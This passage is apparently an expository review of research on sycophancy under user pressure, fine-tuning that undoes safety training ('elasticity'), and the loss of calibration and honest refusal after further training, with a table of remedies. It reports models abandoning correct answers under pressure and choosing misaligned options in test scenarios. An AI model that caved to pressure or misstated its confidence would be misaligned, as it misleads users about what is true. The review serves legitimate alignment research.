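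Repeated pressure doesn't always make models more sycophantic. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, two of the five models showed less sycophancy in their reasoning under multi-turn pressure than under single-turn pressure, with a drop of 26 points for Grok 4.2 Reasoning. Appeals to authority were more effective than appeals to other people's opinions when the pressure lasted a single turn, but less effective over several turns. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), three older models gave in more often to opinions spread over several rounds than to a single opinion, but pushback with no content swayed Gemma-2-9B on only 0.8% of questions.

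An obvious remedy would be to train on whole arguments instead of single prompts, but Tang and colleagues didn't test any remedies. Training a model to do well on their benchmark would be risky because the user in it is always wrong. As with consistency training, developers would need to include examples in which the user is right.

### Safety training and the pull of pretraining

People first worried about later fine-tuning because it could undo safety training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which a little fine-tuning made models with strong safety training unsafe again. Fine-tuning on harmless data could also weaken safety behaviour, so a company could do this by accident.

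Ji and colleagues explain this fragility by the amount of data behind each behaviour. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. They then ask what happens when a small new dataset disturbs a model trained on a huge body of pretraining text and a much smaller set of alignment examples. Their answer resembles the law for springs joined end to end, in which the weaker spring stretches further:

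size of dataset × change in the model's KL divergence from that dataset ≈ the same for every dataset

If pretraining used ten trillion tokens and alignment one billion, the disturbance would move the model 10,000 times as far from the alignment data as from the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues call the resulting tendency to return to pretrained behaviour "elasticity". In their experiments, trained behaviour deteriorated quickly at first, then more slowly as the model approached its pretrained state. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data.

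The derivation assumes that the model learns from all the datasets together, but developers train on them in sequence, and their order may matter as much as their size. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives some reason to think so. It added text about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining of models with 6.9 billion parameters. After post-training, when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, these models chose the misaligned option in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 34% for models that had the same post-training but had not been pretrained on the extra text. Ji and colleagues would expect a trait learned in pretraining to persist in this way. But adding such text only in the last 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well as adding about ten times as much throughout (15.2% against 13.2%), which is hard to explain by quantity alone.

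The post-training in that experiment included no reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews studies that add similar text between pretraining and post-training. The effects lasted through reinforcement learning in one study but tended to disappear during reasoning training in another.

All these results concern safety or values. They show that later training can undo earlier training, but refusing to help with a crime and stating confidence accurately may not be equally fragile habits. Base models are often well calibrated when they answer briefly, so if elasticity pulls a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, the model might even regain that form of calibration while losing the habit of stating its confidence in words.

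### Calibration and honesty after further training

A direct test would train a model to be calibrated or to resist bias, fine-tune it on something unrelated, and measure the first habit again. There seems to be no published test of this kind for resistance to bias, and hardly anything for calibration. It would also need a control model that skipped the first training but had the same later fine-tuning. The share of the habit that survives would then be

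(trained model − control) after the later fine-tuning ÷ (trained model − control) before it

In Damani and colleagues' experiment, calibration error on unfamiliar tasks was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with a reward for correctness alone, a gap of 0.25. If both models were then trained to write legal summaries and their errors became 0.35 and 0.45, the gap would shrink to 0.10, or 40% of the original benefit. Without the correctness-only model as a control, it would be unclear how much of the RLCR model's change came from losing the habit and how much from the ordinary effects of the new training.

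The available measurements are from models without such training, and for sycophancy they differ even on the direction of change. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured three open models at successive stages and found that sycophancy was well established by the end of supervised fine-tuning and that preference training often added little. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of 17 models in which alignment tuning increased sycophancy and reasoning training reduced it. Model size may explain some of the conflict. Across 56 open models, *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) found that instruction tuning could make small models easier to mislead but usually made large ones harder to mislead.

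Later training can also introduce sycophancy through data that have nothing to do with it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), preference training on neutral examples passed a teacher model's sycophancy on to its student, so a developer could not have caught the problem by searching the examples for flattery.

The evidence of harm is clearer for calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) found that several open models were significantly worse calibrated after instruction tuning. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measured stated confidence on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In one case, ordinary fine-tuning on another task raised the Brier score, where higher is worse, by 14.7 points. The size of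 such changes depends on when training stops. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that one extra pass through the data could lower a measure of how well confidence identifies poor outputs by as much as 0.29.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, come closest to testing whether trained habits last. They study on-policy training in which the teacher sees a worked demonstration or a correct solution. As in Kim and colleagues' experiments, the student copies the teacher's certainty without having the solution. To fix this, they still train the student to match the teacher's reasoning, but replace the teacher's stated confidence with the student's own success rate over several attempts. A student that solves a problem in five of eight attempts learns to state about 63% confidence.

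Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B first on using software tools and then on chemistry questions, and tested it on chemistry. Calibration error was 0.513 with the ordinary method and 0.126 with the corrected confidence figures. Their name for the first result, "calibration forgetting", doesn't quite fit, because the ordinary method had never taught the model to be calibrated, and the error was already 0.486 when the model trained on science questions alone. The test was also on the second task, so it doesn't show whether calibration learned in the tool training lasted through the chemistry training. The experiment does support keeping a calibration target in every stage of training.

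Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a related habit, admitting ignorance, in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, whose questions all have answers, and the model became much less likely to decline unanswerable questions. To test whether it could still recognise them, they trained simple classifiers on its internal activations. The classifiers separated answerable from unanswerable questions well, even when trained on the original model and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model could apparently still recognise unanswerable questions, though it declined them less often.

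Shi and colleagues also point out that training on honest refusals restored the behaviour within 60 steps. This is weaker evidence than the classifiers provide, because a model can learn to refuse more often without learning when to refuse. For example, a model that declines every question scores about 67% on F1, one of their measures, if half the questions are unanswerable. A safer measure is how much more often the model declines unanswerable questions than answerable ones. The table gives this difference in percentage points for three of the five honesty tests, along with accuracy on HotpotQA.

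| Treatment after fine-tuning | False premises | Non-existent concepts | Known unknowns | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 13.8 | 50.1 | 30.7% |
| Examples in the prompt | 7.1 | 3.3 | 27.1 | 30.7% |
| Training on refusals | 20.9 | 8.9 | 53.8 | 27.1% |
| Preference training for honesty | 25.8 | 14.4 | 55.1 | 29.0% |
| Restoring selected weights | 17.6 | 35.8 | 62.0 | 30.3% |

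The last row is the team's own method. It finds the parts of the network that matter most for honest refusals and least for the new task, restores their values from before fine-tuning, and adjusts them to work with the rest of the network. The method did best on two of these tests and barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA, but on false premises it left the model less selective than no treatment did. Prompting, which relies on knowledge the model still has, did worst.

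Other remedies try to limit the damage during fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues recommend label smoothing, which trains the model to give the next word in an example a probability of, say, 90% instead of 100%, with the rest spread over the other words. The model then gains nothing by becoming more certain than that. The method helped preserve calibration but worked much less well in some settings, which Huang and colleagues link to the model's internal width and vocabulary size. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* adapts the learning rate to the loss, which cut the rise in the Brier score from 14.7 points to 9.1.

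The proposed causes predict different results for the missing experiment. If elasticity is the main problem, a calibrated model should move towards its base model's behaviour whatever the new data contain, and larger models should do so more strongly. If fine-tuning only suppresses the expression of doubt, classifiers should still find the doubt inside the model, and a brief repair should restore its expression without loss of accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* blames developers' priorities, arguing that training improves what they measure and that they rarely measure calibration. If so, the loss of calibration should depend on the new objective, and a model also rewarded for calibration during fine-tuning should lose little.
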